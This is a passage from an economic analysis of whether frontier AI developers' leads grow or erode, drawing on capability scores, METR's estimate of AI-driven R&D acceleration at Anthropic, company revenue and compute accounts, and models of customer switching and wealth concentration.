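The ECI scores allow a crude version of the test, with differences in points used as a proxy for differences in log size. The table covers the period from 1 September 2025 to 13 August 2026 for the nine developers that ranked highest at the start.

| Developer | 2025 score | 2026 score | Gain minus average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | -1.8 | -1.8 |
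| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | -4.2 | -6.0 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 | -2.2 | -8.2 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | -1.8 | -10.0 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | +4.6 | -5.4 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 | -0.3 | -5.7 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 | +3.3 | -2.4 |
| Mistral | 135.3 | 142.5 | -6.3 | -8.7 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | +8.7 | 0.0 |

The running total is negative at every cut-off, as it must be for the distribution to be stable. The developers that started in the lead gained less than average, and two of the three largest gains went to the developers that started seventh and ninth.

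This result is fragile because the condition concerns long-run averages, and one year provides only one sample. For the seven leading developers of September 2024, the same calculation over the following year gives +6.0 at the second cut-off, which fails the condition. Errors in the starting scores also make a pass more likely, just as they bias an estimate of lambda downward.

Ownership of compute shows the opposite. The five largest owners have gained share, so together their holdings grew faster than the total. Revenue might show the same pattern, but the test needs a series of market totals over time. One estimate, cited by You and Bye, is that the entire generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, of which OpenAI and Anthropic already earn more than half.

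Even a clear failure would not prove feedback, since a few firms with lasting outside advantages would fail the test too.

### Gibrat's law as the dividing line

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Gibrat's law is the natural benchmark for these tests because it corresponds to a lambda of zero.

At the dividing line, inequality still grows because no catch-up offsets each year's luck. If yearly shocks to log size have a standard deviation of 0.2, the log sizes of firms that start equal have a standard deviation of 1.0 after 25 years, and a firm one standard deviation above the average is 2.7 times the typical size. In the rank-based models, all the alphas are zero here, so the stability condition fails and one unit eventually holds almost everything, even though its size never helped it grow. Rising concentration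 and an increasingly secure leader can therefore appear without any feedback.

Ordinary firms are often close to this line. *The Relationship Between Firm Size and Firm Growth in the US Manufacturing Sector* (Hall, 1987) found that Gibrat's law held for larger firms but that smaller firms grew somewhat faster than the law predicts.

The regression of growth on starting size also tests the law, which predicts a slope of zero. For the nine AI developers, the slope is -0.32 a year with a standard error of 0.30, so catch-up is the best guess, but zero is well within the margin of error. Leaving out Meta, which recovered from a very weak 2025, changes the slope to +0.11, so the regression is weak evidence about the regime.

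### Convergence clubs

A single slope can also hide a split in which the leaders converge with each other but leave everyone else behind. *Transition Modeling and Econometric Convergence Tests* (Phillips and Sul, 2007) introduces a method for finding such groups, known as convergence clubs.

They divide each unit's log size by the group's average log size, which gives 1 for a unit exactly at the average. H_t is the average squared distance from 1 in period *t*. If the whole group is converging, H_t falls toward zero. After dropping roughly the first third of the data, they fit

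log(H_1 / H_t) - 2 × log(log *t*) = constant + *b* × log *t*

Phillips and Sul reject convergence for the whole group if *b* is more than 1.65 standard errors below zero. They then look for clubs, which are smaller groups that do converge. Starting with the units that are largest at the end of the period, they find a core that passes the test, add any other units that fit, and repeat the process with the rest. In *Economic Transition and Growth* (2009), they applied this method to 152 countries from 1970 to 2003. They rejected convergence for the world as a whole but found several clubs.

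Eight of the nine AI developers in the table may be forming a converging group. Across all nine, the standard deviation of scores barely changed during the year, rising from 5.2 to 5.4 points, but without Mistral it fell from 4.8 to 2.7. Mistral had dropped almost 13 points behind the nearest other developer. Choosing which developer to exclude after seeing the scores makes this pattern look cleaner than it is, so a formal procedure would help.

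Two dates are far too few to run a convergence-club test. The ECI is also a poor scale for one because its zero point is arbitrary. The nine developers' average rose from 142.5 to 156.0, which would cut H_t, the test's measure of relative dispersion, by about a sixth even if every gap in points stayed the same. A different zero point would change that figure. Growth makes the zero point irrelevant in long series, but with only three years of AI scores it could determine whether the test finds one club or two.

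## Does AI speed up its own development, and does the leader keep the gain?

A technology lead reinforces itself only if better AI speeds up AI research and rivals don't get the same benefit. This feedback is the most important parameter in Sytsma's simulations, where nearly every hundredfold income gap came from a run in which the technology gap widened itself. Acceleration and retention need separate measurements. Acceleration is how much faster a developer's models improve than they did before AI contributed much to research, after removing the effect of extra compute. Retention is how much of that extra pace rivals still haven't matched a year or so later.

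Companies and outside researchers published a lot about acceleration in 2026 and hardly anything about retention.

### Why a shared speed-up widens nothing

Sytsma starts from an estimate by Eth and Davidson (2025) that the efficiency of AI software, meaning algorithms and training methods, doubles about every six months, a log growth rate of 1.4 a year. Suppose a leader's software is twice as efficient as a follower's and both improve at that rate. After a year, each is about four times as efficient as before, and the lead is still twofold. If AI research assistants double both growth rates, each becomes about 16 times as efficient in a year, and the lead is still twofold. If they double only the leader's rate, the lead grows to eightfold.

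If the rivals were already growing at different rates, doubling both rates also doubles the difference between them. If AI agents also do the copying, imitation becomes twice as fast too, and the gap passes through the same sizes in half the time. But if imitation still depends on people changing jobs or publishing papers, the outside advantage doubles while lambda stays the same, so a stable log gap settles at twice its former size.

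### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

The most direct evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because METR's staff did the work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

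The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

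The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. All of these figures are for well-specified tasks, and the link to messier work is uncertain.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

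Progress has also sped up before for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found that progress across the field has accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures. The best fit used separate trend lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, then improved two to three times as fast. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning model appeared, so reasoning models may explain some of the contrast METR measured.

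Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Both thresholds help detect acceleration, but a company could cross both while its lead over rivals was shrinking.

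### Twice the progress takes far more than twice the labour

Cotra uses the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Capability depends on both training compute and software, and growth in training compute did not speed up, so software progress had to more than double, to perhaps 2.5 or 3 times its old rate. If software used to supply half of all progress, it has to triple its rate to double the total, because compute still contributes only half the old pace. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast.

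Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments follows its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about its size and AI's share of it, which implies four to nine times the labour. Each improvement also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's best guess for the present is about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

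In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although available compute had also grown. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks had generally risen between January and July. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

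Success rates vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

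None of these counts measures a speed-up in progress. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined how well a rise in code output indicates faster progress. If work other than coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace it, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its activity figures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

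### Experiments may be the bottleneck

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiments use compute too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting the growth in experiment compute cuts the share of the acceleration attributed to AI from about 80 percent to less than half.

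Tadepalli's example uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute doubles relative to that path, doubling labour is enough, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the speed-up in log terms. The argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, so it is weaker evidence than a disclosed figure for research compute would be.

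The difference matters for divergence because a rival with enough funding could also gain from extra experiments. The leader would be turning money into technology through the direct channel that Sytsma's model omits, whereas a gain that comes from better AI belongs in lambda_x.

A recent episode at OpenAI hints that compute is scarcer than research ideas. In August, security restrictions limited work on the company's Astra-class models. Within a week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on those models fell by 59 percent. Work on other models expanded enough to absorb about 85 percent of the freed compute, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

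Even so, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

### Could software progress sustain itself?

Eth and Davidson argue that once AI automates AI research, software progress might keep accelerating even without more chips. Better software would provide more and better automated researchers, which would improve the software further. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this loop into three parts: how much research labour better AI supplies, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much that effort improves AI.

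The strength of the loop is the product of these three effects. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency doubles research labour, and that each doubling of labour adds as much as 0.55 (the exponent in Greenblatt's formula) of a doubling of total effort. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of effort yields more than 1.8 doublings of software efficiency. If experiments were not a constraint, just over one doubling would be enough. Below the threshold, each round of improvement is slower than the last.

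Davidson thinks METR's evidence makes the first response much stronger than it had seemed, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. The evidence also rules out the strictest bottleneck views, because progress roughly doubled without hitting a bottleneck. But the best reply to the original argument still holds, which is that researchers have to test their ideas and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. A bottleneck that doesn't slow progress at twice the old pace could do so at five times. Some algorithms may also work only at scales nobody has trained yet, in which case software could not advance far without more hardware. Davidson, who helped make the original argument, still calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

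This dispute bears on lambda_x. If two developers have the same staff and compute and learn nothing from each other, the gap between them widens when progress is self-accelerating, because the leader improves faster, and narrows when progress slows as it goes, because the follower does. Leakage lowers lambda_x below the value the loop alone would produce, so gaps can still shrink in a self-accelerating field, as in Burtsev's two-developer example.

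### Where the RAND ceiling of 0.5 comes from

Sytsma's highest value for lambda_x comes from a short formula:

share kept × share that matters × (speed-up - 1) × 1.4

Sytsma sets the share kept at 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains as a lasting gap after diffusion. Sytsma sets the share that matters at 0.5, meaning that half of software progress raises productivity across the economy. The speed-up is 4, from a range of 3 to 6 based on Eth and Davidson. Multiplying gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

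With a speed-up of 2, the result is 0.18. That is the natural figure to try after METR's assessment, but the formula multiplies software progress alone, and Cotra's reasoning puts the software speed-up at 2 to 3. The share kept matters just as much:

| Software speed-up | Leader keeps nothing | Keeps 25% | Keeps 50% | Keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
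| 4 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 2.10 |

Sytsma supports these assumptions with estimates that algorithms account for 40 to 60 percent of improvements in frontier AI. These estimates are at best indirect support for the 0.5, since they describe where AI progress comes from, not how much of it reaches the wider economy. They provide no evidence for the 25 percent, which is a guess.

The formula also assumes that only the leader has automated research. If the follower has a weaker version, the term in brackets should be the difference between the two speed-ups. With speed-ups of 2.5 for the leader and 2 for the follower, the formula would give 0.09.

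A deeper problem is that the formula doesn't calculate a feedback coefficient. It takes the leader's extra growth and keeps a fraction of it, which leaves a difference between two growth rates. Sytsma's text partly acknowledges this, describing the step as a mapping into "an implied differential growth rate". But in the gap equation, lambda_x multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the log gap is exactly 1, a 2.7-fold lead. Starting from a lead of about 10 percent, they give very different futures:

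| Years | Growth difference of 0.53 a year | Lambda of +0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1-fold lead | 1.1-fold lead |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 15-fold | 4-fold |
| 10 | 210-fold | 190 million-fold |

Using the number as a lambda makes small leads grow too slowly and large ones far too fast. A constant difference in growth is also an outside advantage rather than runaway divergence, and it ends when the follower automates its own research.

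Estimating lambda requires knowing how much the speed-up increases as AI improves. METR's estimate allows a rough attempt. Suppose Anthropic's software growth rose steadily over the year from 1.4 to 3.5, a 2.5-fold speed-up, and AI caused 80 percent of the rise. Software efficiency would have gained about 2.45 in log terms, while AI added 1.7 to its growth rate. Dividing 1.7 by 2.45 gives a lambda of about +0.7 a year before any leakage. The share that matters cancels out because it scales the gap and its growth equally.

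With an erosion rate of -0.30, the fastest in Sytsma's range, the total would be about +0.4 and the lead would run away. With the diffusion rate in Gan's model, roughly -1.3, the total would be about -0.6 and the lead would fade. So even if the research loop is strong, we can't tell which regime applies until someone measures the erosion rate.

This +0.7 could easily be too high. More staff and more experiments also raised the pace. In addition, METR compared average rates before and after October 2025, which doesn't establish that the pace was still rising a year later. If the pace jumped once and then stayed level while the models kept improving, better AI is no longer adding speed and this part of lambda is close to zero. Repeating METR's measurement in late 2027 would help settle that.

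### What leaks to rivals

Rivals can get hold of both the discoveries that AI helps a developer make and the AI itself. A developer that sells its best model gives rivals a research assistant about as good as its own, even if it stops publishing its research. Rivals still need money to use it. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 of AI a day in August, at the prices customers pay. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days would cost $1.75 million per researcher.

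A developer can keep a model's research benefits to itself for a while by delaying release. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public could buy a comparable model. If that model alone had doubled the pace of software progress at Anthropic, and rivals had matched that pace as soon as they could buy a comparable model, the delay would have given Anthropic a 1.5-fold lead in software efficiency. A fixed delay gives only a one-off lead unless each new model speeds up research more than the last.

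*Anthropic Risk Report* is a commentary on the company's own report on its models as of mid-July 2026, including an unreleased system called Model 2. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The commentary lists several possible reasons for withholding it, including the worry that it would speed up others. Mowshowitz also notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

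Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that it knows things its rivals don't and that they could use them quickly. The redactions are evidence that Anthropic is trying to keep its gains through secrecy, but not of how much leaks anyway through departing staff or models' answers.

| Route | What to measure | Current evidence |
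|---|---|---|
| Publication | How many of a leader's techniques appear in papers, and how long after first use | No good series for leading developers |
| Staff movement | Whether a rival's models improve faster after it hires from the leader | Anecdotes |
| Copying models' answers | Compute saved by training on a stronger model's output | Rough estimates from Epoch AI |
| Secrecy | Time from a private discovery to a rival's first use of it | Redactions show intent only |
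| Delayed release | Days between internal use and sale | Known for a few models |
| Rivals' own automation | The same speed-up test at every developer | Detailed for Anthropic, partial for OpenAI |

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace rose by 90%, while the pace across all developers rose by 40%. On a crude reading, other developers failed to match more than half of Anthropic's extra pace, over twice the share that Sytsma assumed. But the 40% figure includes Anthropic's own models, and under either of METR's explanations for the difference, part of it is an artefact of the scores. One year is also too short to tell which gains will last. For example, reasoning models gave OpenAI a clear lead in September 2024, but DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model four months later.

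Better measurements are feasible. OpenAI's November post includes its own version of the ECI, so two leading developers now track their unreleased models on similar scales. Scoring both sets of models on the same tests would show whether one company's speed-up exceeds the other's, and whether the difference lasts. An assessor with METR's level of access at both companies could also record when each began using a given technique. The gap between the two dates would measure leakage directly, and the assessor could publish it without describing the technique.

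## Do AI revenue and use feed back into a growing lead?

A lead can also widen through use and revenue. Better models attract more use, which brings in revenue to pay for the compute that goes into still better models. The AI industry as a whole is clearly growing this way. But this loop widens a lead only if the leader gains proportionally more from it than its followers. The reverse happened between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, when OpenAI earned far more but Anthropic's compute grew faster.

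| Link | Parameter in Sytsma's model | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models bring more use | Deployment response (rho) | Customers stay with a supplier that is good enough |
| More use brings more revenue | None; income rises directly with use | Price cuts |
| More revenue brings more compute | Reinvestment response (mu) | Chips are sold out, or profits go to shareholders |
| More use brings better models | Learning from deployment (beta) | Usage data adds little that rivals lack |
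| More compute brings better models | None | Rivals copy the results |

Price cuts have so far offset only a small part of the revenue from extra use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts cancelled about a tenth of the gain.

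### What the companies earn and spend

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares on the stock market. Parekh points out that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure was about two and a half times its revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents per dollar of revenue five quarters later. The ratio rose again in the third quarter because compute spending reached nearly $10 billion, including about $5 billion on short-term contracts. The company said such capacity costs significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

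The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's unpublished accounts for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

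| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending per dollar of revenue | All operating costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $1.25 | $2.60 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $1.48 | – |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | – | $2.51 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $0.48 | $0.92 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | – | $2.09 |
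| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | almost $0.60 | $1.03 |

The two companies' figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 金融界. This makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is. OpenAI's 2026 cost figures also exclude stock compensation, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion in the third quarter. None of the figures separates research costs from the cost of serving customers.

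The largest owners of compute spend much more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans add up to as much as $740 billion, or 1.8 times the 2025 total, although not all of it is for AI.

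Epoch AI noted in May that these companies' capital spending equaled most of their operating profits. By October, according to The Next Web, free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta had turned negative, which means their capital spending exceeded the cash their operations generated.

### Why the share reinvested is a poor guide

A very high ratio may mean only that a company has little revenue, not that the feedback loop is strong. These ratios can exceed 100 percent when investors or lenders pay the difference, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

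Adding up every company's spending doesn't help show whether revenue widens a leader's lead either, because some of what a leader reinvests ends up as capacity for its followers. When OpenAI pays Microsoft for compute, Microsoft can use that revenue to build data centers that it rents to OpenAI's rivals.

Two firms can reinvest the same share of their revenue in compute without the leader's relative lead growing. Suppose the leader has $20 billion of revenue and $40 billion of compute, and the follower has half as much of each. Both spend half their revenue on new compute. Ignoring wear, both fleets grow by 25 percent, and the leader's stays twice as large. The ratio would also stay the same if both firms spent a tenth of their revenue, or all of it.

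The regime depends on mu, the marginal response of capacity growth to an extra unit of lead. Suppose the leader's revenue rises from $20 billion to $24 billion while the follower's doesn't change. The log revenue gap then rises by 0.18, and mu is the resulting extra growth in the log compute gap divided by 0.18.

| What the leader does | Its compute spending | Growth of its fleet | Its compute lead after a year | Mu |
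|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys no more than before, because chips are sold out | $10 billion | 25% | 2.00-fold | 0 |
| Spends half of the extra revenue | $12 billion | 30% | 2.08-fold | 0.22 |
| Spends all of the extra revenue and borrows $2 billion more | $16 billion | 40% | 2.24-fold | 0.62 |

In all three cases both firms began by reinvesting 50 percent, so that figure could not have told anyone which case they were in.

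In the middle case, both firms keep reinvesting half their revenue, yet mu is more than twice the top of Sytsma's range because their fleets are growing quickly. Reinvesting a constant share moves the compute lead toward the revenue lead, which is 2.4-fold here, and does so faster when new purchases are large relative to the existing fleet. The compute lead stops growing once it reaches 2.4-fold, unless the extra compute has meanwhile brought in more revenue.

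### What Anthropic's accounts show about the margin

Anthropic's marginal compute spending, the amount it adds for each extra dollar of revenue, has differed considerably from its average spending per dollar of revenue. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, including about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute spending by about $2.2 billion, or 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Between the second and third quarters, compute spending rose by around 80 cents for each extra dollar. Average spending per dollar of revenue rose much less over the same period, from 48 cents to just under 60.

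These marginal figures come closer to measuring mu than the averages do, but they still don't measure it. They are in dollars rather than capacity, and in the third quarter many of those dollars bought expensive short-term rentals. They also compare Anthropic with its own past rather than with a rival. Causation runs both ways too, because Anthropic can't serve more customers until it has more compute.

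Long contracts may also make Anthropic's compute over the next few years depend more on what the company expected in 2026 than on how far ahead it is by then. Its commitments, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, come to about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts seven of the contracts at $630 billion in total and finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of that amount. The company will have to pay for this capacity even if its revenue lead disappears.

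A researcher could estimate mu directly from unexpected changes in revenue. When a rival's release unexpectedly takes customers from a developer, the researcher could record how much compute each company orders over the next two years, beyond what it had already contracted, and compare those orders with the change in the revenue gap. Even half a dozen such episodes would provide better evidence than anything in the accounts.

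### Investors can help followers or leaders

Outside finance can cut the link between a company's revenue and its compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion of cash from operations and $110.8 billion from financing, 28 times as much. Most of that money is unspent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. For now, the money mainly makes Anthropic's promises to data center owners credible.

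Investor funding seems to have helped Anthropic, the follower, narrow OpenAI's compute lead in 2025. OpenAI's revenue that year was 2.8 times Anthropic's, so a positive mu should have widened the compute gap. Instead the log gap fell from 0.61 to 0.38. Even with mu at zero, the fastest erosion of a hardware lead in Sytsma's range would have reduced it by only 0.19. If the compute estimates are right, something else favoured Anthropic, and the obvious candidate is funding from investors betting on its growth. But the estimates are uncertain enough that the true fall could have been much smaller.

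Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, but investors are still narrowing the gap between them. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic aims for $1.4 trillion in its stock-market debut, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's valuation is 89 percent of Anthropic's, although its third-quarter revenue was only 59 percent of Anthropic's. To raise $50 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 4.0 percent of itself, and Anthropic 3.6 percent. If OpenAI were valued at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic, it would have to sell about 6 percent.

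Investors also favor developers that are already succeeding. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's at $965 billion (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*), in the same quarter that its revenue passed OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Few other developers could raise nearly as much. Investors may therefore be keeping Anthropic and OpenAI level with each other while helping both pull further ahead of other developers.

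This support for followers could also stop suddenly. OpenAI's third-quarter costs were about twice its revenue, so without outside money it would have to cut them by roughly half to break even. Its investors have reason to be nervous, since Landymore reports that in October OpenAI gave its annualized revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. If they lost confidence, the gap could widen because the follower had lost its funding, though it would look like feedback from the leader's success.

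Private investors strongly favour the leading country. Stanford's AI Index reports $109 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2024 and $9 billion in Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly twelve to one. Anthropic alone raised more than that American total in the first half of 2026. But these figures exclude Chinese state funding and what large companies in both countries spend from their own profits. The ratio also measures only the size of the investment gap in a given year, which isn't enough to establish feedback. Evidence of feedback would be a change in the ratio after China's lag behind the US had lengthened or shortened, with export controls and government policy held constant.

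### Do customers follow the best model?

Customers take up new models quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Rho concerns a lead over rivals, so this figure isn't evidence of a high rho. A customer who moves from one Claude model to the next raises the percentage without OpenAI losing any business.

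Quarterly growth is a little more informative. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. In the same quarter, OpenAI's growth recovered to nearly 50 percent, helped by new models and steep price cuts. Some customers evidently respond to which company is ahead. But OpenAI changed its models and prices together, so these figures can't show how much of the response was due to quality.

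Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent. This measure usually compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then, so as a group they are spending around nine times as much. It doesn't show that customers are loyal, because very large increases from a few can offset the loss of many others, and a company that buys from both Anthropic and OpenAI counts as retained by both.

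PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analyst's note, argues that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months but that switching costs last. The half-life is the analyst's judgement, not a measurement. If it applies to the log gap, lambda_x is between -0.7 and -1.4, similar to the value implied by Gan's model.

Even if switching costs last, they wouldn't necessarily favour runaway divergence. Suppose that a given lead in quality would eventually win a given lead in use, and that customers move toward that lead in use at a steady rate. If they switch half as fast, a leader with better models gains users half as fast, which halves rho. A leader whose models are no longer better also loses users half as fast, which halves lambda_z. Both sides of the condition for a runaway deployment loop halve, so the process slows but the regime stays the same. The regime depends more on how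 large a lead in use a better model would eventually win, which none of the figures above measures.

A developer could measure the response by giving a random half of its business customers a new model a month early, but it would struggle to see what those customers spend elsewhere. A cloud company that sells several developers' models could run the same test and see from its bills whether the early group moved spending away from rivals or used more AI overall.

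### Does use improve the next model?

This is the link with the least evidence, which is why Sytsma gave beta such a wide range.

AI developers can probably learn something from how customers use their models. Users bring problems that a developer's own staff would never think of, and coding agents leave a record of which code passed its tests. But a developer probably learns much less from the millionth request for spreadsheet help than from the thousandth. Many business contracts also bar developers from training on customers' data, and businesses now supply most of OpenAI's revenue. Developers can learn from their own staff's use of their models too. Anthropic merges more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude, according to PitchBook, and any rival with a decent coding model can learn in the same way without any customers.

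Recent history suggests that volume of use alone isn't decisive. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a huge head start in users and now has more than 100 million paying users, yet Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in revenue and model capability. Beta could still be large in particular kinds of work, such as coding, where Anthropic was strong and feedback from use is probably most valuable.

Any developer with enough customers could estimate the part of beta that comes from data. It would take one partly trained model and finish training it several times, using the same amount of compute each time. One version would learn from all of the past year's usage data, another from a random half, and another from none. The developer would compare how much work each version gets done, on a scale with no upper limit.

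Suppose the version with all the data were 5 percent more productive than the one with half. A twofold difference in use is a log gap of 0.69, and a 5 percent advantage is a log gap of 0.049, so beta would be about 0.07 a year. The deployment loop then could not overcome the fastest erosion in Sytsma's simulations, even with rho at its maximum of 1. With a 20 percent advantage, beta would be 0.26, and the loop would overcome that erosion if rho were above about 0.4.

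The experiment would miss what staff learn from watching customers, because that doesn't pass through the training data. A sudden ban on a product in one large country could help capture it, if the developer lost a known share of its users but kept its funding and compute. The developer's progress over the next year, compared with that of rivals that kept their users, would reflect both what staff learn from customers and what models learn from usage data.

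## What do movements in wealth rankings reveal?

Much of what AI companies earn ends up as personal wealth. Forbes magazine ranks the 400 richest Americans every year, and newcomers can push old fortunes down that list even while the share of wealth at the top keeps rising. Their arrival is therefore weak evidence that wealth is spreading out. Better evidence comes from how fast existing large fortunes grow compared with total wealth, and from what makes them grow.

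### How a group's share of wealth grows

For a fixed group of people, the growth of their share of all wealth follows from simple accounting:

growth of the share = return × fraction of the return saved + saving from wages / wealth - growth of total wealth

Suppose a rich group earns 7 percent a year on its wealth after tax, saves 90 percent of that and has negligible wages, while total wealth grows by 3 percent a year. The group's share of wealth grows by 6.3 - 3 = 3.3 percent a year and doubles in about 21 years. A group that already owned a fifth of all wealth would need about 24 years, because its own growth would make total wealth grow faster.

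Saving from wages helps small fortunes catch up. If total wealth grows 3 percent a year, a household with $200,000 that earns a 4 percent return and saves half of it sees its share of total wealth shrink by 1 percent a year, because its own wealth grows only 2 percent. If it also saves $10,000 a year from its wages, its wealth grows 7 percent and its share grows by 4 percent, faster than the rich group's share. The same $10,000 adds almost nothing to a billionaire's wealth. Wage saving therefore pushes lambda, the feedback coefficient, below zero.

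A higher return raises lambda if it results from the size of the fortune, but it is an outside advantage if it comes from skill the investor would have had regardless of wealth.

### Luck alone can produce a heavy top
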